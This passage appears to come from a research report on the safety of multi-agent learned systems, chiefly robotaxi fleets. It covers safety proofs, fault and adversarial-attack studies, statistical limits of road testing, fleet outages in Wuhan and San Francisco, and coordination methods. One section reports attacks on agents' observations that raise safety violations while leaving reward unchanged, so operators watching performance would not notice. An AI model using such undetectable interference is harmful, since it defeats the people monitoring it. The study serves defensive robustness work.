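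Guo and colleagues prove that the whole group stays safe, but in continuous time and under several assumptions. Each agent must know its neighbours' exact positions and velocities, and a suitable control must always exist. An agent moving in a plane can also have at most two limits active at once, because it can adjust its motion in only two directions.

The researchers trained the method with three agents and measured two rates. The safe rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run. The success rate is the share that stay safe and reach their goals. The table compares two versions of the controller, one that uses a simple rule of heading for the goal and one that uses the learned policy.

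| Task | Safe, simple rule | Success, simple rule | Safe, learned policy | Success, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6% | 49.2% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8% | 71.0% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 96.9% | 48.2% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Reach assigned goals with bicycle-like steering | 97.2% | 54.7% | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Drones, simplified dynamics | 99.6% | 42.9% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
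| Drones, realistic dynamics | 98.6% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

In the simplified drone task, the learned policy more than doubled the success rate but hardly changed the safe rate. Safety came mostly from the fixed controller, while progress came from learned coordination. Even with learning, about a third of the agents with bicycle-like steering stayed safe but did not reach their goals.

The safe rates are slightly below 100 per cent despite the proof. Guo and colleagues trace the violations to differences between the theorem and the software. The simulated controller acts in discrete steps, estimates its neighbours' states and considers only the three nearest objects. In a crowd, more than two limits can also become active at once, and the controller's compromise may not satisfy them all. The proof's assumptions are therefore most likely to fail where agents are closest together.

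The trained policies also worked with up to 21 agents on a map of the same size, and the safe rate stayed close to 100 per cent. This rate is the share of agents that stay safe, but an operator may care about the share of runs in which every agent stays safe. If each of 21 agents had a 99.83 per cent chance of staying safe, independently of the others, about 3.5 per cent of runs would include at least one unsafe agent. That percentage would be lower if unsafe agents came in pairs, as they do when two agents collide.

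### Late messages and failed agents

All these proofs assume that information arrives on time. Designers can allow for a known maximum delay fairly easily. If two drones never approach each other faster than 4.8 m/s and no position report is more than 0.3 seconds old, the true gap is at most 1.44 metres smaller than the reported one. The drones can stay at least 2 metres apart by keeping the reported gap at 3.44 metres or more.

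No fixed safety margin covers a communication link that fails completely, so designers have to decide what an agent should do when it receives no messages. Stopping keeps the agents safe, but one broken radio can then hold up every agent waiting for a message from it. If the agents carry on instead, traffic keeps moving but safety is no longer guaranteed.

A failed agent also endangers others whose safety depends on its behaviour. The formula of Guo and colleagues assumes that two agents approaching each other will both brake. With a closing speed of 4 m/s and braking of 2 m/s² each, the braking part of the margin is 16/8 = 2 metres. If one drone doesn't brake, the other needs 16/4 = 4 metres, and they get too close unless the fixed margin d₀ covers the extra 2 metres. Treating every other agent as an obstacle that won't brake would prevent this, but it doubles the braking distance and leaves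 less room in a crowd.

If the agents' promises to one another are ordered, a fault in one agent removes the guarantee only for agents that rely on it, directly or through others. In a circular contract, the whole group may lose the guarantee.

One way to prepare agents for faults is to include faults in training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that learns when a fault would do the most harm and which agent should have it. The component is penalized for each fault, so it uses them sparingly. On a simulated road network, it concentrated faults at junctions and at the points where cars enter and leave.

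In a food-gathering task where one of four agents at a time malfunctioned at random moments, the agents earned an average return of 0.65 after ordinary training and 0.94 after training with chosen faults. In the road network, this training also reduced the share of runs with a collision. Faults matter most in small teams, where no other agent can take over from the one that fails. In a combat game, the training raised the return by 115 per cent for a team of three but by only 9 per cent for a team of eight. Mguni and colleagues averaged these results over only three training runs. Their method does not use a safety filter during operation, so it makes failures less harmful but does not rule any out.

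### Hostile interference

An attacker can target the weakest point, which random faults hit only by chance. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far safety degrades when an attacker interferes with what some agents observe. They tested policies trained to keep the average cost of safety violations within a budget. In one task, six agents jointly performed a robot-hand manipulation. The table gives the safety cost per run under the most harmful attack that did not reduce the reward. The last column shows the effect of random disturbances of the same maximum size.

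| Training algorithm | No attack | One agent affected | Two agents | Three agents | Three agents, random disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 128.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 50.1 | 46.9 |

Interfering with just one agent raised the safety cost for every algorithm. The policy trained with MAPPO-Lag had a perfect record in normal operation and under random disturbance, but not under attack, so a test with random noise would have missed this weakness.

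Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cost added at a single step, which grows with the square of the number of affected agents and in proportion to the size of the disturbance. By this bound, three affected agents could add nine times as much cost as one. In the table, they added between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much, well below that worst case.

The reward did not fall, so an operator who watched only deliveries or journey times would not have noticed the attacks. Zhu and colleagues suggest also comparing the system's predicted safety cost with its actual safety cost. They did not test shields or barrier functions. A shield could block some of the unsafe actions the attacks caused, but only if it had accurate data on the agents' positions.

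## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

Safety proofs hold only where their assumptions do, so a developer who uses a shield or a barrier function still has to find out how often the real machines fail. The acceptable rate of fatal accidents is so low that a test of ordinary length will probably include none. The developer then has to work out how much a record without any proves.

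### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing on every mile, and that a failure on one mile makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

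p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A warehouse operator who wants to show fewer than one collision per million aisle crossings therefore needs about 3 million crossings without a collision. A car company that wants to show fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles needs about 300 million miles without one.

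A single failure makes the test longer. After one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, so the car company needs 474 million miles. After two, it needs 630 million.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than that would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

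At the time, these distances seemed out of reach, but by June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in this table were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

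| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Waymo needed far fewer miles for this comparison than RAND calculated for deaths, because crashes with serious injuries are more common. At the human rate of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would show an improvement. Waymo's count of three is small enough that it could have occurred by chance even if the long-run average were as high as 8.8, but 8.8 would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

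Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury count to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same method on the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

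The comparison has several limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. The cities where it operates have hardly any snow, and the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The older cars in the human average probably explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

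A crash enters the serious-injury count only if Waymo can obtain the police report. If the count had missed two serious-injury crashes, the reduction would be 91 per cent instead of 95. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, which RAND's question was about.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has made a separate comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports Austin as the exception, although Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The result for a single city can evidently depend on which crashes are counted and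 which benchmark is used, but both studies find a large improvement overall.

Nobody can make the same comparison for most other fleets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Other companies don't volunteer their mileage as Waymo does, so their crash rates are unknown.

Waymo's figures are good evidence of how often its cars crash under the conditions in which they have been driving. Most of the vehicles around them had human drivers. If robotaxis became a large share of traffic, they would mostly be reacting to one another, and the record would be weaker evidence of how they would perform.

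### Whether simulation matches the road

Developers can drive far more miles in simulation than on roads, but the rule of three then bounds the failure rate in the simulator. The rate on the road is

p_road = p_sim + g,

where g is the effect of everything the simulator gets wrong. More simulated miles reduce the uncertainty about p_sim and leave g as it was.

Suppose a simulator leaves out a hazard that a car encounters once in 10 million miles, and the policy fails in one of every ten of those encounters. The missing hazard alone adds one failure per 100 million miles. The developer could simulate 300 billion miles without a failure and still have a car that misses the target on the road. Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km between incidents has this weakness, because the cars met only careful copies of themselves.

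Tests can also overcount failures. In the Waymax tests, replays of recorded human drives registered collisions that almost certainly never happened.

A developer can estimate g by comparing simulated and real rates of common events. For example, a simulator that predicts 20 minor scrapes per million miles passes the test if the cars have 22 and fails if they have 60. A million miles is enough for this check, but a simulator that predicts scrapes accurately may still be wrong about high-speed crashes, which involve different behaviour.

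Reconstructing real accidents is another way to study the rare events that road testing takes longest to produce. Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the set contains only crashes that human drivers had, so the method cannot reveal a new kind of accident that only the software would cause.

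### Whether the policy stays the same

The rule of three assumes that p stays constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a fatal crash, but runs ten versions of its software for 30 million miles each. For the current version, the test supports an upper bound of only one fatal crash per 10 million miles. A version with five times the target rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles would still have a 22 per cent chance of driving its 30 million miles without a fatal crash.

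Waymo's main results combine all its software versions. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable if the question is whether the company's cars have reduced crashes so far. For each new release, Waymo relies on a separate set of tests and acceptance criteria.

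How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed. After a correction to one map, nearly all of it probably does. Retraining a group of agents together can invalidate much more of it, because every car's partners change at once and the group may settle on a different convention, as two separately trained fleets can. If the convention changes, miles driven under the old one are weak evidence of how the cars will share a junction.

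### When failures are not independent

The rule of three also treats every mile as an independent trial. If 100 cars drive through the same storm with the same software, the result is closer to one trial than to a hundred.

Let ρ be the correlation between failures in any two of m cars exposed to a shared cause. With independent failures, the variance of the number of failures is mp(1 − p). Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

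mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger a correlated sample must be than an independent one to give an equally precise estimate. For 100 cars and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so 300 million miles provide about as much information as 27.5 million independent miles. The upper bound rises from one failure per 100 million miles to about one per 9 million.

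A correlation of 0.1 may sound small. For rare failures, it means that once one car has failed, each of the others has about a 10 per cent chance of failing too. Adding more cars to the same conditions soon stops helping:

| Cars sharing a cause | Equivalent independent cars, ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent cars, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |

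With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of cars would be worth only ten independent ones.

The elevenfold loss is exact for the precision of an estimated failure rate, but it is only a rough guide when testing finds no failures. In that case, the loss depends on how the shared cause works. If each day has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution that gives the same correlation of 0.1, the loss is about fourfold.

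Correlation between crashes does not overturn Waymo's injury results. Most crashes happen on different days in different places, so they probably have few causes in common. Even an elevenfold loss of effective data would leave the equivalent of about 17 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 94. Correlation is a more serious problem for rare failures that affect many cars at once, for which the average rate can be misleading.

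Two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 cars can both average one stopped car per day but fail in very different ways. In the first, each car has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day, independently of the rest. Ten or more cars break down on the same day about once in nine million days, and a single tow truck can handle the fleet's breakdowns. In the second, all the cars work except on one day in 1,000, when they all stop and block the city. This happens about every three years.

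Adding cars cannot shorten the testing of the second fleet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the whole fleet stops on fewer than one day in 1,000, the operator needs 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without such a stop.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*, and traffic police put the number of cars at 100 or more.

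ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the most specific explanation of the stoppage, attributing it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. Losing the connection triggered a fallback called the minimal-risk strategy, which made each car stop where it was. Customer service also told a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) that there was a network fault. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

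Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and ifeng also reports several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help.

For a single car that has lost contact, stopping may well be the safest fallback, and tests on one car at a time would show it coming to rest without a collision. But when scores of cars on a ring road did the same thing, stopping created a hazard.

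Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. China withheld robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In August some cars returned to Wuhan's outer districts, where traffic is simpler.

By mid-2026, Baidu had counted more than 240 million km of fully driverless travel. That distance provides a good deal of evidence about ordinary driving but much less about losing the cloud connection, because kilometres driven with a working connection don't test what happens without it.

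### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

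Waymo (2026) later gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars entered or were already in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes ordinary traffic delays. The figure of 1,593 counts stops rather than cars, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The authority also reports that someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times.

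A queue can suddenly turn many small requests into a shared failure. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Cars hardly wait when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 every minute, and a car joining it after half an hour waits 15 minutes. Each car still behaves as its designers intended, and a test with one car at one dark junction would find nothing wrong.

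*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm that the city's emergency services recorded. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

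The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to write reports, but it accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Waymo's crash statistics would include this harm only if it involved a collision, so a fleet with an excellent injury record can still delay an ambulance.

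Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the related danger that an earthquake could leave hundreds of cars unable to reach any remote worker. The power cut also affected mobile networks. Waymo attributes the problems its cars had then to a backlog of requests, not a lost connection, but both kinds of failure come from many cars relying on the same help.

Waymo has added an alarm for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power, and it sees no remaining safety issue for the commission to address. But the city argues that the risk grows with fleet size. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, whose earlier research measured how long drones wait for an operator, take a similar view and want operators to obtain additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to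 Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Waymo's new alarm and map of power cuts addressed the cause of the December failure, but six months later a different cause led to a similar failure. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards. More than 30 of them blocked the only parking area for the show for hours, according to KQED. Some ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them.

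SFCTA's *Executive Director's Report* (2026) summarizes a letter to the state in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo and the city had coordinated in advance. He added that the manual overrides that let emergency workers move the cars reportedly did not work as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Its reply did not give a technical cause.

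ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries, though one car with passengers drove over a lit firework.

Waymo was one cause of the gridlock, but Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, also points to larger crowds than the city had expected and the large number of private cars. Uber, which blamed Waymo's vehicles in a letter, competes with Waymo for passengers in the city.

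The flat batteries suggest how a traffic jam can make itself worse. A car that waits long enough runs out of power, becomes an obstacle, and makes the cars behind it wait longer. Suppose each stuck car causes an average of r others to get stuck. One initial failure then leads to 1/(1 − r) stuck cars in total, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the jam keeps growing until something outside it changes, such as tow trucks arriving. Because r is higher on a crowded street than on an empty one, cars that passed a test on an ordinary evening can fail badly on a holiday, even with the same software.

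### A recall and a drone show

Waymo's recall of June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 cars. A recall applies to every vehicle with the same defect. In a fleet of nearly identical cars, that can be almost all of them, whereas human drivers don't all have the same faults.

Machines that don't use machine learning can also fail together, as happened at a drone show in Sydney in May 2026. The drones in a typical light show only follow precomputed routes, but they all fly in the same weather and depend on the same positioning signals and control software.

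### Learning or shared dependence

None of these events is known to involve multi-agent reinforcement learning. Waymo's explanation of what happened during the power cut concerns remote assistance, and the press accounts of Wuhan concern a communications link. Learned components could still have contributed. Baidu has not published its findings, and a learned part of Waymo's software could have affected how often the cars requested help.

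Shared links and fallback behaviour explain the failures in Wuhan and during the power cut better than learning does. If Apollo Go's cars had followed entirely hand-written driving rules but kept the same cloud connection and fallback, they would presumably still have stopped. Most of them could have avoided blocking a ring road with the same driving software if they had been able to reach the roadside without the cloud. Chinese regulators seem to agree. A draft safety standard completed in June 2026 would require a car to handle a lost connection with its own onboard system, as ifeng reports, however that system was developed.

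The 4 July gridlock is harder to classify because Waymo has not explained it. ABC7 San Francisco has also reported a "standoff" between three Waymo cars that caused a traffic jam, which sounds more like the deadlocked crossing than a broken link. But hand-written rules can also cause that kind of deadlock, as they did with the four careful cars.

People who worry mainly about learning can fairly reply that these events can't be used to judge its risks. If no fleet on the road is known to coordinate through multi-agent reinforcement learning, its absence from the accident reports shows only that companies have hardly used it. There is also reason to expect learning to make shared failures worse, because agents that run the same network have the same blind spots. Engineers can read a hand-written fallback and consider what happens if 100 cars use it at once, but they would need experiments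 to discover that the cars had learned a habit of stopping.

Using several suppliers would reduce this shared dependence, since fleets with different software are less likely to stop for the same reason. But separately trained fleets may have incompatible conventions, so the operator or the city would be exchanging one risk for another.

Developers can cause the triggering event on purpose instead of waiting years for a rare shared failure. For example, they can cut the link to 100 cars on a closed track or overload the remote staff in an exercise. The rate of fleet-wide stops from a given cause is the rate at which that cause occurs multiplied by the probability that it stops the fleet. After 300 realistic and varied drills without a failure, the rule of three puts that probability below 1 per cent. If the link fails about once a year, the fleet should then stop for that reason less than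 once a century.

Such drills take much less time than 3,000 days of waiting, and they test the group instead of one car. But they cover only the causes that someone thought to include. A drill for lost connections would not have prepared Waymo for a queue of requests over working links, and a drill for power cuts would not have shown what happens when 30 cars wait in a crowded car park until their batteries run down.

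## Whether learned conventions work with people and other fleets

A drill with 100 cars from one fleet tests how those cars behave together, but it reveals little about how they will behave around human drivers or another company's cars. Self-play has the same limitation because every training partner runs the policy being trained. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) describes agents trained this way as overfitting to their partners, much as a single agent can overfit to its environment.

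Researchers call the missing test zero-shot coordination. In it, agents that trained separately must work together the first time they meet, without practice or any chance to adjust their policies. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

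Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. The first nine are indistinguishable, so strangers who each pick one of them at random match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They do far better if both choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

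Self-play never finds this solution, because two copies of a policy can settle on one of the levers worth 1 point. In the experiment, self-play agents scored the full point with their training partners but failed with separately trained agents. Agents trained by other-play scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

Other-play needs a list Φ of the game's symmetries. These are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that change nothing important, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. Self-play maximises the return J(π₁, π₂) of two policies that trained together. Other-play maximises

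J_OP(π) = E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling from Φ. In practice, each agent gets its own relabelling at the start of every episode. An agent that has learned to pull lever 3 then finds its partner pulling lever 7, and the habit stops paying.

On a narrow road with no rule about sides, a convention of keeping left earns 10 points with a self-play partner but only 5 on average under other-play. If the cars could also slow down and creep past each other for 7 points, other-play would choose that. It trains agents to do without a convention, which is safer with unfamiliar partners but worse than a traffic law that everyone follows.

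Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange a limited number of hints. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed, and then paired them.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
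|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods would have scored about the same in a test that paired each agent only with its training partner. One self-play agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

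In a small test using a card game, twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Other-play removes only the symmetries that its designers list. One other-play agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are shuffled. A policy that has learned to ignore arbitrary signals would also miss conventions that people already have, such as the meaning that drivers in one country may give to a flash of the headlights.

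### Two drivers and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues' experiment with American and Indian rules for emergency vehicles shows how two workable conventions can clash on the road. The drivers were two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about each country's rules, and the researchers reviewed them by hand before fine-tuning one copy on each set.

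In each simulated scene, an ambulance approached two drivers from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in words, and each driver chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance. They did not measure crashes.

The mixed pair failed in most scenes, far more often than unmodified models did. But the researchers did not compare it with two copies fine-tuned on the same rules, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning. They call the experiment simple and caution that it may not reflect cars with complex sensors and continuous control. A real manufacturer would also know which country's law applied. Informal habits are harder to deal with because no law lists them.

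### A penalty for departing from human driving

A developer can train a policy to adopt the conventions people already use, rather than to avoid conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) introduced a method for this called HR-PPO, which penalizes a policy for departing from human driving behavior. Researchers had used similar penalties in games such as Diplomacy, and HR-PPO applied them to self-play driving.

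The method first trains a reference policy τ to imitate recorded drivers. It then trains the driving policy π by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the reference:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( γᵗ r(oₜ, aₜ) − λ D(τ ‖ π) ) ].

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence D compares the two policies' action probabilities after the same observation o:

D(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a | o) ln[ τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ].

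It is zero when the probabilities are the same, and it grows large when the policy almost never does something that people often do.

Suppose people give way 80 per cent of the time in a certain situation at a junction, but a car earns 0.1 more if it goes first. The best policy for this single decision depends on the weight as follows.

| Weight λ | How often the car gives way |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
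| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.06 | 40% |
| 1 | 78% |

With a small weight, the car keeps its own convention and surprises drivers who expect it to give way. A large weight makes it copy people closely, including their mistakes and any errors in the recordings. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, so the figures in this example do not apply to real training.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine weights from 0.001 to 0.2 and preferred 0.06. Their reference policy learned from 30 minutes of driving and left the road in 15 to 19 per cent of test runs. The trained cars left the road more often as the weight rose.

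The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes from Waymo's recordings. One policy drove either every car in a scene or only one car, with the others repeating the recorded movements of real traffic. The table gives the share of cars that hit another vehicle.

| Policy | With copies of itself | Among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% |
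| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The self-play policy's collision rate tripled when it drove with partners that were not copies of itself. HR-PPO's rate more than doubled but was still much lower than the self-play policy's. Among recorded drivers, HR-PPO was no safer than the imitation policy, but it reached its destination in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 44 per cent for the imitation policy.

### What 30 minutes of human driving can add

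In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They again used as little as 30 minutes of human driving, but ran 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The reward was only 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, so any more human-like behavior had to come from the separate penalty.

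The table compares this method with plain self-play and with SMART, a model that imitates human driving. A collision counts as the policy's fault if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. This excludes most cases where a recorded car, which cannot brake, hits it from behind.

| Policy | Human driving used | Collisions with copies | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers | Left the road among recorded drivers |
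|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. As a result, the share of runs in which it reached its destination without either problem rose only from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent.

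With human data, the remaining collisions were less violent. Only 2.0 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3 per cent without human data. The risk of serious injury rises substantially at that level. The cars trained with human data also took 64 time steps per trip instead of 38, kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions.

On Waymo's realism benchmark, which compares simulated traffic with recordings on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART scored 0.755 despite its higher collision rate, so a high realism score does not mean that a policy is safe.

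The 30 minutes includes only the human driving that the reference policy imitated. Self-play took its streets, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When self-play used only 10 of these scenes, a policy with the same 30 minutes of human driving had an at-fault collision rate of 14 per cent.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. Among recorded drivers, the at-fault rate was 4.9 per cent for plain self-play, 2.6 per cent for self-play with 30 minutes of human data and 2.7 per cent for SMART. When the other cars followed a simple rule for keeping a safe gap, the rate was 3.8 per cent for plain self-play and 2.8 per cent with 30 minutes of data. With three hours of data it was 3.6 per cent, too close to 3.8 to count as an improvement. The benefit of human data is therefore less certain when the other cars react, as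 real drivers do.

### SPACeR and the problem of measuring realism

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) replace the small imitation policy with a stronger reference, a model trained on a large set of Waymo's recordings. During training, this model receives the whole scene and gives each car a probability for each of 200 short movements. The policy being trained receives only information from within 50 metres. It gets a bonus for movements the model rates as likely and a penalty for diverging from the model's probabilities.

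SPACeR reverses the divergence, using D(π ‖ τ) instead of D(τ ‖ π). This mainly penalises actions that people would hardly ever take, and it penalises a car less for always following one of several common human habits.

The table gives results on Waymo's benchmark. CAT-K is an imitation model and also SPACeR's reference.

| Method | Realism | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 3.8% |
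| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 4.4% |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% |
| SMART | 0.720 | 17% |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 6% |

SPACeR clearly improved realism, but its collision rate varied by about one percentage point, so its lead over self-play on collisions could be chance. One policy drove all the vehicles in each run, while pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings. The collision rates therefore mostly show how often copies of the same policy collide with one another, rather than with vehicles driven by people or other policies.

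A good reference model was not essential, since the trained policy still reached 0.732 for realism with a much smaller one that scored only 0.636.

The realism score has flaws. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park and the SPACeR car drove straight on. It stayed on the road but lost points for not following the recording. Chang and colleagues also note that the benchmark can favour cars that repeat collisions caused by sensor errors in the data.

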